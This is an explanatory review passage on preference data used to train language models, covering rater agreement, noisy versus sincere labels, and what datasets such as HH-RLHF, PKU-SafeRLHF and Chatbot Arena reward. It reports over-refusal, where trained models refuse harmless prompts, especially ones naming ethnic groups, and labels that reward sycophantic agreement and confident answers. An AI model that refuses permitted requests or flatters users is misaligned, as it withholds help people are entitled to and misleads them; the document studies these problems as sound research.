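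Other evidence comes from narrower collections. *Ideation Arena* (2026) had 105 researchers compare pairs of AI-generated research ideas, and 3,888 of the pairs were judged by at least two researchers. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) measured how often language models disagreed about whether items in BeaverTails, a collection of safety labels, were safe. The table again uses weighted kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement.

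| Domain | Dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed requests | MultiPref, unfiltered | Kappa 0.268 |
| Mixed requests | HelpSteer2, unfiltered | Kappa 0.389 |
| General requests | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Kappa 0.896 |
| Science and mathematics | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Kappa 0.894 |
| Code | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Kappa 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | HelpSteer3-Preference, filtered | Kappa 0.857 |
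| Research ideas | Ideation Arena | 56.8% of pairs, for overall quality |
| Safety of content | BeaverTails, judged by language models | 80 to 90% of items |

After filtering, general requests and code have almost the same kappa, so these figures can't show whether raters disagree more about one than the other. Percentages can't be compared with kappas. Language models also usually agree with one another about safety more than people do. Researchers agreed little about ideas, which fits the view that open-ended tasks divide people but could also mean that ideas are hard to judge.

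*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 labels on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Reward models' scores also correlated less with average human ratings on contested pairs. Part of that drop may be a statistical effect, because correlations shrink when the average ratings barely differ.

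Most of the best-known datasets can't be used for this comparison, because HH-RLHF, PRISM, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback have one rater per pair and SHP doesn't record who cast its votes. But for Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues collected labels from at least ten people on each of 2,582 sets of responses.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Suppose response A would get 60 per cent of the votes against response B. This could happen if everyone prefers A but raters carelessly click at random 80 per cent of the time, since A would then get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent. It could also happen if every rater reads carefully, and 60 per cent prefer A while 40 per cent prefer B.

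A dataset with one label for each of 1,000 such pairs would contain about 600 votes for A and 400 for B in either world, so minimising the Bradley-Terry loss would produce the same score gap in both. A developer should give everyone A in the first world, but doing so in the second would disappoint two users in five.

To tell whether a 60/40 split comes from careless raters or from raters who want different things, researchers need more than one label from the same person, either on different pairs that raise the same issue or on the same pair twice. Two people would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent in either case, and even 25 labels from 25 people would only give a better estimate of the split.

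### Raters who differ consistently

Community Alignment allows the first approach, since its median rater made 67 comparisons. Movva and colleagues used these data to extend their regression for each feature, giving every rater r a separate slope:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β_r z + γℓ), with β_r drawn from a normal distribution with mean β and standard deviation τ

As before, z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in length. A large τ means the feature's effect on choices varies a lot from rater to rater. The group fitted a regression for each rater and pooled the slopes, allowing for the uncertainty in each slope.

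The preference for paragraphs over lists had the largest spread by far. From its mean and spread, the group estimated that 18 per cent of raters prefer paragraphs. The other shares in the table follow from the same normal distribution.

| Feature | Mean slope β | Spread τ | Raters who lean the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Prose instead of an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
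| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

When the group split the raters into two halves and repeated the analysis, the two rankings of features by spread correlated at about 0.77. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the 18 per cent figure depends on the assumption that slopes follow a bell curve. If 44 per cent of raters had a slope of −0.85 and the rest ignored formatting, the mean and spread would be about the same, yet nobody would prefer paragraphs.

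Differences between groups of raters are harder to explain by inattention. The effect of paragraphs varied with raters' age, education and gender, while the effects of sustainability and spiritual reflections varied with their politics. Careless raters should show weaker preferences on every feature, and carelessness would not obviously make the group differences depend on the subject.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether a rater's taste in formatting helps predict their choices. They fitted a general model to people with few labels. For each of the others, they used up to 16 conversations to adjust the model's weight on paragraphs, and predicted that person's remaining choices. AUC rose by up to 1.1 per cent. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those with the clearest formatting differences gave larger gains. The group personalised formatting because it carries little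 risk, whereas adjusting to a user's politics could create an echo chamber.

The small gain suggests that formatting taste explains only a little of the disagreement. Other tastes may explain more, but Community Alignment has too little data per person to estimate many of them at once.

### The reply from those who clean labels

Even if all of these results are correct, rater error could still explain most splits. If each rater picks the better response 84 per cent of the time, the rate implied by 73 per cent agreement between two people, all four raters agree on only about half of the pairs (0.84⁴ + 0.16⁴ ≈ 0.50), so random mistakes alone would split the other half. MultiPref's 39 per cent leaves out splits where nobody felt strongly, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a high rate of disagreement doesn't prove that raters have different tastes. Removing disputed labels also improved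 benchmark scores in experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, though nearly all of those benchmarks had checkable answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that some labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers call such responses non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and may give a different answer a few months later. Raters may also construct a preference on the spot from whatever they happen to notice.

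The researchers looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

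These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because the group selected them for being inconsistent. PRISM's participants also rated several first replies side by side. A greeting might deserve a lower score next to a better one, and participants could still choose the same greeting of the two even if their scores changed.

### Labelling the same pair twice

Showing raters the same pair twice would reveal whether they disagree because they are careless or because they want different things. In the 60/40 example, careful raters would always repeat their choice, while careless ones would repeat it only 52 per cent of the time.

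Real raters probably have both different tastes and occasional lapses. Let s be how often a rater repeats a choice, b how often two raters agree, and q how often their underlying preferences match. If mistakes are independent and equally common for everyone, then:

q = (b + s − 1) / (2s − 1)

Suppose two raters agree with each other 73 per cent of the time (b). If each rater also repeats their own choices 73 per cent of the time, then q, the share of pairs on which both truly want the same response, is 1, and mistakes explain all the disagreement. If each rater repeats their own choices 90 per cent of the time, q is about 0.79, so the two truly want different responses on roughly one pair in five.

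Few published tests provide the numbers for this formula. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68 per cent. The rate was 73.9 per cent where they had first called a response much better and 58.6 per cent where they had called it slightly better. Ten people are a small sample, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. Still, nearly a third of the preferences changed even though the raters knew what they had wanted from each query. The study can't provide a value for b because each person judged different queries.

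Two other studies found more stable judgements. In *SciArena* (2025), experts compared answers to scientific questions and judged the same pairs again at least two weeks later. A second expert also judged each pair. The paper reports that individual preferences remained stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. Their ratings were consistent when the same pair came back in reverse order, but the correlation between different people's overall ratings was only 0.467. One would expect this pattern if people held stable but different views, although the study measured judgements of similarity, not preference.

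Repeat tests take time and money, and *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that tired or distracted raters may relax their standards. Raters who remember their first answer may also seem more consistent than they are. To limit both problems and the expense, a developer could repeat a small share of pairs in each domain, after a delay and with the responses in reverse order. Other people would have to judge the same pairs to measure b as well.

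A perfectly consistent rater may not express the preference a developer wants to learn. Someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it would pass a repeat test. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, two raters may also understand "helpful" differently, and both would pass if one always rewarded information and the other always rewarded emotional support. Clearer instructions might bring those two into agreement, but would not remove a real difference in taste.

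## What the labels favour on harmful requests

Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a fake vaccine card may get instructions, a refusal, or something in between, such as an explanation of the law and directions to a clinic. The four views of preference labels lead to different predictions about which response the labels will favour.

If labels measure quality with some error, safe replies should beat harmful ones in every dataset, though by less where raters are careless. If labels reward length and presentation, refusals should usually lose because they are short and plain, but do much better against harmful replies of the same length. If labels depend on the setting in which each dataset was collected, refusals should win where raters are asked to spot harm and lose where people want the model to do something for them. If raters want different things, those given the same instructions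 should often disagree about whether a reply is harmful.

### What crowdworkers chose in HH-RLHF

For the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to provoke its models but didn't tell the workers what counted as harm. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the resulting prompts into ten clusters. Four cover violence, drugs, theft and other crimes; five cover racism, insults, sex, cruel pranks and requests for private information; and one contains irrelevant prompts. In one of the irrelevant prompts, a worker asked whether time flows only forward. Another worker asked the model what it would write if it were eating alphabet soup. The dataset has no severity labels, so these prompts count as much in training as those about violent crimes.

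The group then examined the replies that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. They read 400 conversations to develop three categories, then hand-labelled a random sample of 4,200 conversations, a tenth of the 42,000 from Anthropic's first model. They accepted the crowdworkers' views on which requests were harmful and checked only how the model responded.

| Category | What the chosen reply does | Share |
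|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to answer, for example by producing nonsense, repeating the question or not understanding it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority group | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled each conversation once. When they labelled another 400 twice as a check, the overall shares hardly changed, but researchers applying the same categories agreed only moderately on individual conversations (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50). In one of these, the model had said it would prefer the Black Lives Matter movement to be less confrontational, which one researcher called harmful and another called acceptable. The shares in the table are therefore more reliable than any single label.

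A crowdworker could choose a harmful reply because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a user claiming to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man who is in jail for being drunk. The rejected reply suggests accusing him of an earlier killing as well. The chosen reply asks whether the detective has any homeless friends to pick instead. The crowdworker had no good option, but the dataset labels the second reply "chosen", just as it would a thoughtful refusal.

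The Bradley-Terry model can't correct this, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose two replies deserve 9 and 7 on a ten-point scale of harm, and two others deserve 3 and 1. The gap is 2 in both pairs, and nothing in the comparisons shows that the first pair contains no acceptable reply. A reward model could still learn that a clear refusal is best if enough pairs included one. But only about one chosen reply in eight is acceptable, so most pairs teach it to prefer confusion to harm, or mild harm to serious harm. Developers who use DPO often first train the policy to imitate the chosen replies, including even the detective's second answer.

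### Over-refusal after training on HH-RLHF

To see what a model learns from such data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of HH-RLHF. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that they could attribute any change in safety behaviour to the dataset. The first version contained only the helpfulness portion, about 118,000 pairs, and the second was the full training set of 160,800 pairs. The third was the full set without the pairs whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", which left about 154,000. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the chosen replies, then trained it with DPO.

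The researchers tested the models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble unsafe requests. One safe prompt is a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films. Each model responded to every prompt 25 times, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

| Model | Safe prompts refused: helpfulness only | Full | Filtered | Unsafe prompts refused: helpfulness only | Full | Filtered |
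|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

The harmlessness labels contain a useful signal. After training on the full dataset, all three models refused unsafe prompts much more often than safe ones. On a separate test with toxic opening sentences, the chance that GPT-2 would write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 54 to 16 per cent. But the models also refused between a sixth and a third of safe prompts, a problem called over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

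Some of these refusals look more like confusion than caution. The word "sorry" appeared in 20 per cent of GPT-2's responses after training on the full data, compared with 0.1 per cent after training on helpfulness alone. The Pythia model trained on the full data responded to a question about how to terminate a contract with an apology and a statement that it didn't understand, while the version trained only on helpfulness gave an answer. Since 44.5 per cent of the chosen replies in the audit were failures of this kind, the models may have learned to fail in the same way. The phrase search counts many of these apologies as refusals, so the table probably overstates how often the models refused because a request was dangerous.

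Over-refusal affected some groups more than others. Chehbouni and colleagues inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe and 25 unsafe XSTest prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92 per cent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88 per cent of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30 per cent of those with "young" and 20 per cent of those with "older". This broadly matches the data, where words for age are more common in the helpfulness part.

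Filtering out pairs with identity terms lowered the refusal rate for almost every term tested. That supports the idea that the models had learned to associate the terms themselves with danger, although the filtered GPT-2 and OPT models also refused less in general. Removing only 4 per cent of the training pairs cut GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts by almost a third and its refusals of unsafe ones by a fifth. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly. A larger, more recent model might be better at telling a question about a group from an attack on it, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current chatbots.

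The association between identity terms and danger could come entirely from the choice of prompts, so correcting the labels might not remove it. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed about 100 of the most relevant papers citing the dataset and found that half mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, which researchers often treat as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a model can't both give and withhold instructions for killing someone. But refusing a harmless question because it names an ethnic group doesn't make anyone safer, and the experiment suggests that better data could prevent some of these refusals.

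### Safer and safe in PKU-SafeRLHF

PKU-SafeRLHF has much of the information that HH-RLHF lacks. Ji and colleagues labelled every response as safe or unsafe on its own, sorted the unsafe ones into 19 categories of harm, and rated their severity as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professionals or the government to intervene. Severe harm is widespread and lasting, often affects whole groups, and may require a national or international response.

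The separate safety labels help when both replies are bad. Ji and colleagues trained a cost model, which works like a reward model but gives higher scores to more harmful responses. It learns from comparisons and from a label on each response, +1 if harmful and −1 if harmless. If both responses are labelled harmful, the cost model should score both above zero, which comparisons alone can't ensure.

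The group trained three generations of a small Llama-based model on these data, using either separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness or a single overall choice. With separate judgements, the trained models beat their originals on harmlessness in 86.5 to 94.0 per cent of comparisons and on helpfulness in about 87 to 88 per cent. With the single choice, they did so in 86.1 to 88.6 per cent on harmlessness and 81.4 to 84.3 per cent on helpfulness. Separating the two judgements seems to help with both, but the group also used a different training algorithm for each kind of label, which may explain part of the difference.

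In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and found that 82.2 per cent of the chosen responses were unsafe. One reason may be that the responses came from Llama base models fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions, rather than from chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. If both responses comply, even a perfect rater can only pick the less harmful one.

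Label noise does little to explain why the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are usually unsafe. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that only 1.44 per cent of the dataset's labels are noisy, compared with 38.97 per cent of HH-RLHF's. Raters may have identified the safer response almost every time, even when both were unsafe. Correcting the noisy labels would leave nearly all of those unsafe choices unchanged.

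The 82.2 per cent also depends on what GPT-4o-mini classifies as harmful, and other systems classify differently. When Ji and colleagues tested existing safety filters against their own labels, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 5 per cent of the responses labelled unsafe, while Meta's Llama Guard 2 flagged 87 per cent. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-examined labels from PKU-SafeRLHF under stricter rules and found that most changes involved neutrally worded factual material that could still help someone do harm. It attributes these changes to the different rules, not to random noise.

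Estimates of label errors in HH-RLHF also depend on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an automated method to flag 450 suspicious pairs among the 8,552 in the dataset's test set, which includes both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro considered 191 of the labels wrong. At least two of three language models agreed on 118 of those errors, and all three agreed on only 38. A single model can also reach different verdicts depending on how it is asked. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) labelled 443 of their own response pairs twice with the same model, once by having it fill in a checklist for fixed rules and once by asking for a direct verdict. The two methods gave opposite labels for 93 pairs.

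These results partly support the view that raters want different things, because people and models often disagree about where harm begins. They can't show how often the original raters disagreed about this, because measuring that would require labels from several people on each pair.

### Arena voters and refusals

Visitors to Chatbot Arena bring their own requests and don't have to look for harm. Movva and colleagues applied a feature-finding method to seven datasets and found that, in Arena, refusing a request affected the vote more than any other feature. Refusing lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, so a refusal would win only about 35 per cent of comparisons with a response of the same length.

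The table compares features related to harmful requests in four datasets. A positive figure means that the labels favour the more cautious response.

| Dataset | More cautious response | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Refuses a harmful request | +34 points | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives no advice on committing or hiding wrongdoing | +30 | 19% |
| HH-RLHF | Refuses a violent or illegal request | +14 | 9% |
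| Tülu 3 mixture | Refuses a request that breaks content guidelines | −10 | 15% |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate content | −14 | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses disclaimers and noncommittal wording | −21 | 22% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |

Refusals win in some datasets and lose in others. The setting explains this better than random mistakes, which can't account for a reversal. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to pick the more harmful reply, and most of them presumably didn't want instructions on making drugs for their own use. An Arena visitor who asks for a story probably wants to read it. As with jokes and informal language, though, the difference may come from the prompts rather than the raters.

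Length can't explain the 31-point Arena result, because the analysis holds it constant, but formatting may explain part of it. Arena voters favour formatted responses, refusals are often unformatted, and Movva and colleagues didn't control for formatting. In PKU-SafeRLHF, refusing helps, but brief replies without explanation or guidance lose 28 points even with length held constant. Raters there seem to favour replies that decline and also say something useful.

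The descriptions of these features are also approximate. The refusal feature was active in 16 per cent of Arena pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8 per cent, so the feature must also pick up something else, perhaps milder evasions. Another feature, described as producing erotic content instead of refusing, changed the win rate by only 1 point. But the penalty for avoiding sexual content remained when the researchers removed all pairs with an explicit refusal, so voters seem to favour explicit content even when neither model refuses.

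*EvalTree* (2025) raises the same concern about Arena after sorting its prompts by the abilities they test. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 4.72 per cent of all prompts as toxic, but 19.5 per cent of those about communication in sensitive situations. The true shares are probably higher because the tool misses many toxic prompts. Harmful requests are thus concentrated in some topics, and a reward model trained on Arena will learn much of how to score such requests from these votes.

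### Reversing a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues tested how much these votes affect reward models. They trained a reward model from a 3-billion-parameter Llama on the Arena data, then trained others after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They evaluated each model on RewardBench 2, where random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time.

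With the original votes, the reward model scored 8.9 per cent on safety questions, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe answers. After the group reversed 1,000 votes, accuracy rose to 46.2 per cent, while scores in other areas, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. The two Arena releases the group used contain roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so reversing a small share of them had a large effect on safety. By contrast, when Shen and colleagues flipped labels at random, they had to flip 30 to 40 per cent of them to do serious damage.

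The rise shows that training on the votes had made the reward model favour unsafe answers, and that a developer can largely undo this without retraining on a different dataset. The repaired model was still wrong on more than half of the safety questions, and Movva and colleagues didn't check whether it had begun to favour refusals of harmless requests. What happened with HH-RLHF suggests that a developer should test for this before using the changed labels.

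Reversing the same 1,000 votes also changed the ranking of chatbots. Arena ranks models by Elo rating, in which the gap between two models' ratings gives their expected win rates against each other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected win rate against a previously equal rival from 50 to about 66 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Several recent models with high ratings lost the most, and Movva and colleagues take this as a sign that those models refused less often. A model could therefore rise in Arena's rankings just by refusing less.

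### Errors or sincere preferences

Movva and colleagues call many of these votes "misaligned" and describe reversing them as cleaning the data. Reversing them makes sense if the aim is a safe reward model, but that doesn't make the votes label noise. Arena doesn't instruct visitors to penalise harmful content, and someone who asked for an erotic story and voted for the model that wrote one would probably vote the same way again.

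The pairs where the refusal feature was strongest support this reading. Movva and colleagues print four examples, all requests for fiction: a television script describing a cartoon character's indigestion in detail, a comic interview in which a plane-crash survivor implies she ate the other passengers, a story about an anime character who works as an escort, and a story about a woman's sexual relationship with her dog. In each case, one model wrote the piece, the other declined, and the visitor chose the first with no apparent misunderstanding.

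A sincere vote for a harmful answer may reflect dislike of a blunt refusal rather than a liking for harmful content. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. The way a model responded explained about 22 per cent of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent explained almost none. Some Arena voters might therefore have preferred a tactful partial answer to both options.

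Arena's pairs often consist of one response that complies and one that refuses, so they can't show whether voters would prefer a response in between. A visitor who is testing whether a model can be tricked may also vote for the one that complies, and that vote looks the same in the data as one from a visitor who wanted the answer.

Developers have good reasons not to follow some votes, even sincere ones. Preference labels record only what the rater thinks of a response, but much of the harm from criminal advice falls on other people. Someone who wants help stealing from a shop may sincerely prefer clear instructions, for example, and the label would not include the shopkeeper's view. For this kind of request, developers need a rule that does not depend on the votes.

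The case for overruling voters is weaker when nobody else is likely to be harmed. A script about indigestion may be tasteless, but refusing to write it is a product choice on which developers may reasonably differ. Movva and colleagues chose which pairs to reverse by the strength of the refusal feature, which doesn't distinguish such a script from a request that could hurt someone, so their 1,000 reversals apply the same policy to both.

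Developers could make this policy visible by keeping the original votes, publishing the rule they use to overrule them, and reporting results with and without it. Arena's original ranking shows which models visitors prefer, while the adjusted one estimates how the models would do if visitors rewarded refusals in the changed pairs. To learn whether visitors object to refusing or to the way models refuse, Arena could add tactful refusals and safe partial answers to some comparisons, then later show the same visitors a sample of those comparisons again.

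## What the labels favour on advice, opinion and creative writing

Travel tips, opinions on abortion and ghost stories have no answer key to check labels against, so researchers can only find out which kinds of response tend to win and then try to explain why.

### Everyday advice

Movva and colleagues list the features their method found in each dataset. The table shows those most relevant to advice, and its figures are changes in win rate with length held constant.

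| Dataset | What the response does | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives advice without first asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| Reddit | Gives concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement in place of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Asks the poster a follow-up question | +9 | 11% |
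| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests practical steps in place of a change of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Offers cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details | −25 | 27% |

The smaller figures may be due to chance. Only 15 of HH-RLHF's 24 features and 12 of Reddit's 25 passed the group's significance test, compared with 29 of 31 in Community Alignment, the largest of the datasets.

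Crowdworkers on HH-RLHF disliked responses that expressed uncertainty and, less strongly, responses that asked questions instead of giving advice. Someone who asks how to clean a carpet will usually prefer a method to a question about the carpet. But the label covers only the current turn, so it doesn't count any better advice the question might have led to on the next one.

The uncertainty feature covers both models that admit doubt and models that haven't understood the question. Anthropic's early models often seemed confused, so the crowdworkers may have had good reason to choose the reply that at least gave an answer. The list also covers the whole training set, including the harmlessness part, where an evasive reply often counted as less harmful, so the penalty for uncertainty on ordinary requests is probably larger than 14 points.

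Reddit users rewarded definitive answers, but the evidence on personal stories is mixed. One feature gives anecdotes and encouragement a 10-point advantage over practical guidance, but another gives general advice a 7-point advantage over anecdotes. A story that suits a break-up post may be useless in a tax thread. Asking a question helped on Reddit but tended to hurt in HH-RLHF. In a forum, other people are answering at the same time, so one commenter's question doesn't delay the advice.

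For practical advice, Community Alignment's raters liked concrete steps, but answers that depended on the user's circumstances did about as well as firm recommendations.

In all three datasets, responses with usable content tend to win even when the responses are equally long, which fits the view that labels measure quality with some error. But the raters only read the advice and didn't try it, so a specific, confident and wrong suggestion could still win.

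### An aside that looks like a value judgement

Mentioning environmental sustainability carries a 34-point penalty in Community Alignment. The pair about formal outfits suggested that raters mostly objected to the change of subject rather than to environmentalism. In another pair, a beginner asked how to build a website. The rejected answer recommended a host that runs on renewable energy, while the chosen one began with the site's purpose and audience.

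A third example is less clear. The question was what was driving the growth of remote work. The rejected answer named environmental concerns, and the chosen one named wellbeing and work-life balance. Both addressed the question, and the rater may simply have thought wellbeing mattered more.

Other features on the list support the idea that irrelevance is the main cause. Answers gained 20 points when they didn't emphasise community, 19 when they didn't emphasise technology and 14 when they avoided a financial angle. Answers about luxury lost 10. It's hard to think of a political outlook that would explain all of these, but any of the themes would be a distraction in an answer about something else. The model wrote most of these answers in response to a request for diverse values, which probably led it to add themes that the prompt didn't call for.

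Raters' values still play some part, since the size of the sustainability penalty varied with their politics and country. A developer could separate the effect of values from that of irrelevance by measuring the penalty only on prompts about the environment, such as a request for low-carbon travel. If the penalty disappeared on those prompts, irrelevance would explain it.

### Expressed confidence

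The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF could teach a policy to sound sure of everything. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence, and Movva and colleagues think the penalty supports that finding.

A more recent experiment suggests that preference training doesn't always have this effect. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback prompts with a newer Skywork reward model. With the ordinary reward, the Llama's stated confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. When they added a penalty for long responses, the Llama became more confident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly.

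Neither result shows how raters judge answers that admit uncertainty. Researchers could test this by showing raters a correct answer with and without a phrase such as "I'm not certain", then doing the same with a wrong answer. Raters who can recognise the mistake should prefer the version of the wrong answer that admits uncertainty. Those who can't may choose the confident version of both answers, and their labels would then reward confidence regardless of accuracy.

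### Contested questions

PRISM's participants talked to models about abortion, religion and other disputed subjects. They mostly preferred responses that gave information without taking sides.

| What the response does | Change in win rate | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences in place of a refusal or brief acknowledgement | +44 points | 23% |
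| Gives substantive information about abortion | +11 | 4% |
| Discusses religion neutrally | +9 | 6% |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| Asserts firm opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Expresses uncertainty in place of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Says nothing substantive about Israel and Palestine | −18 | 2% |

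Participants disfavoured responses that stated firm opinions, though less than responses that declined to take any position. Movva and colleagues conclude that participants wanted the model to engage with the subject and present several viewpoints.

The data support the preference for substance much better than the exact penalty for having an opinion. Only 13 of the 23 features passed the significance test, and some nearly identical features have opposite effects. For example, an impersonal tone without first-person opinions gains 5 points, while an informational tone that avoids personal opinions loses 8.

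An 8-point penalty for firm opinions could arise even if most people want the model to take their side. Suppose a model takes a side on abortion and 8 per cent of raters always prefer a neutral answer. The other 92 per cent are evenly divided on the issue. They like an answer that shares their view best, a neutral one second and an opposing one least. The opinionated answer then wins 46 per cent of its comparisons with a neutral answer and loses 54 per cent, a win-rate change of −8 points, because the votes of the two camps cancel out.

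PRISM's result is therefore compatible with raters wanting different things, as well as with a general preference for balance. A refusal satisfies neither group of raters, so both have a reason to vote against it, which would explain why raters penalise refusing to engage more than taking a side.

### Agreement with the user's beliefs

If raters want a model to take their side, their labels may also reward sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues examined existing preference data in 2023 and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. But a good answer will often agree with the user, for example when the user says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain.

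In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made a claim. They used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether the claim was valid, then to score each response from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit support).

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
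|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59 per cent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The gap in Community Alignment is small partly because about 70 per cent of its pairs were equally agreeable, which gave raters few chances to reward agreement. Two members of the research group, Milli and Nickel, had also helped create Community Alignment.

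The next table splits the gap by the kind of claim.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
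| Unsupported, about what the user is like | – | – | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF is on valid claims, where agreeing is usually right. Its crowdworkers showed little preference for agreement with invalid moral claims, which is where Arena voters favoured it most. Arena voters' preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones, while the crowdworkers' preference fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

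The setting could explain this difference. A crowdworker on HH-RLHF was playing a user, whereas an Arena visitor who describes a quarrel may really be having one and want support. Li and colleagues likewise found that Arena users who expressed an opinion most favoured responses that supported it. But the individual figures are uncertain, because each category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to be included. With 100 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way.

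The overall gaps are more reliable. Bhattacharjee's group repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These two models and the original scorer often disagreed about which response in a pair was more agreeable, but all three found a positive gap in every dataset, with the smallest in Community Alignment. The gaps are raw differences, so agreeable responses may win partly because they are also longer or more direct.

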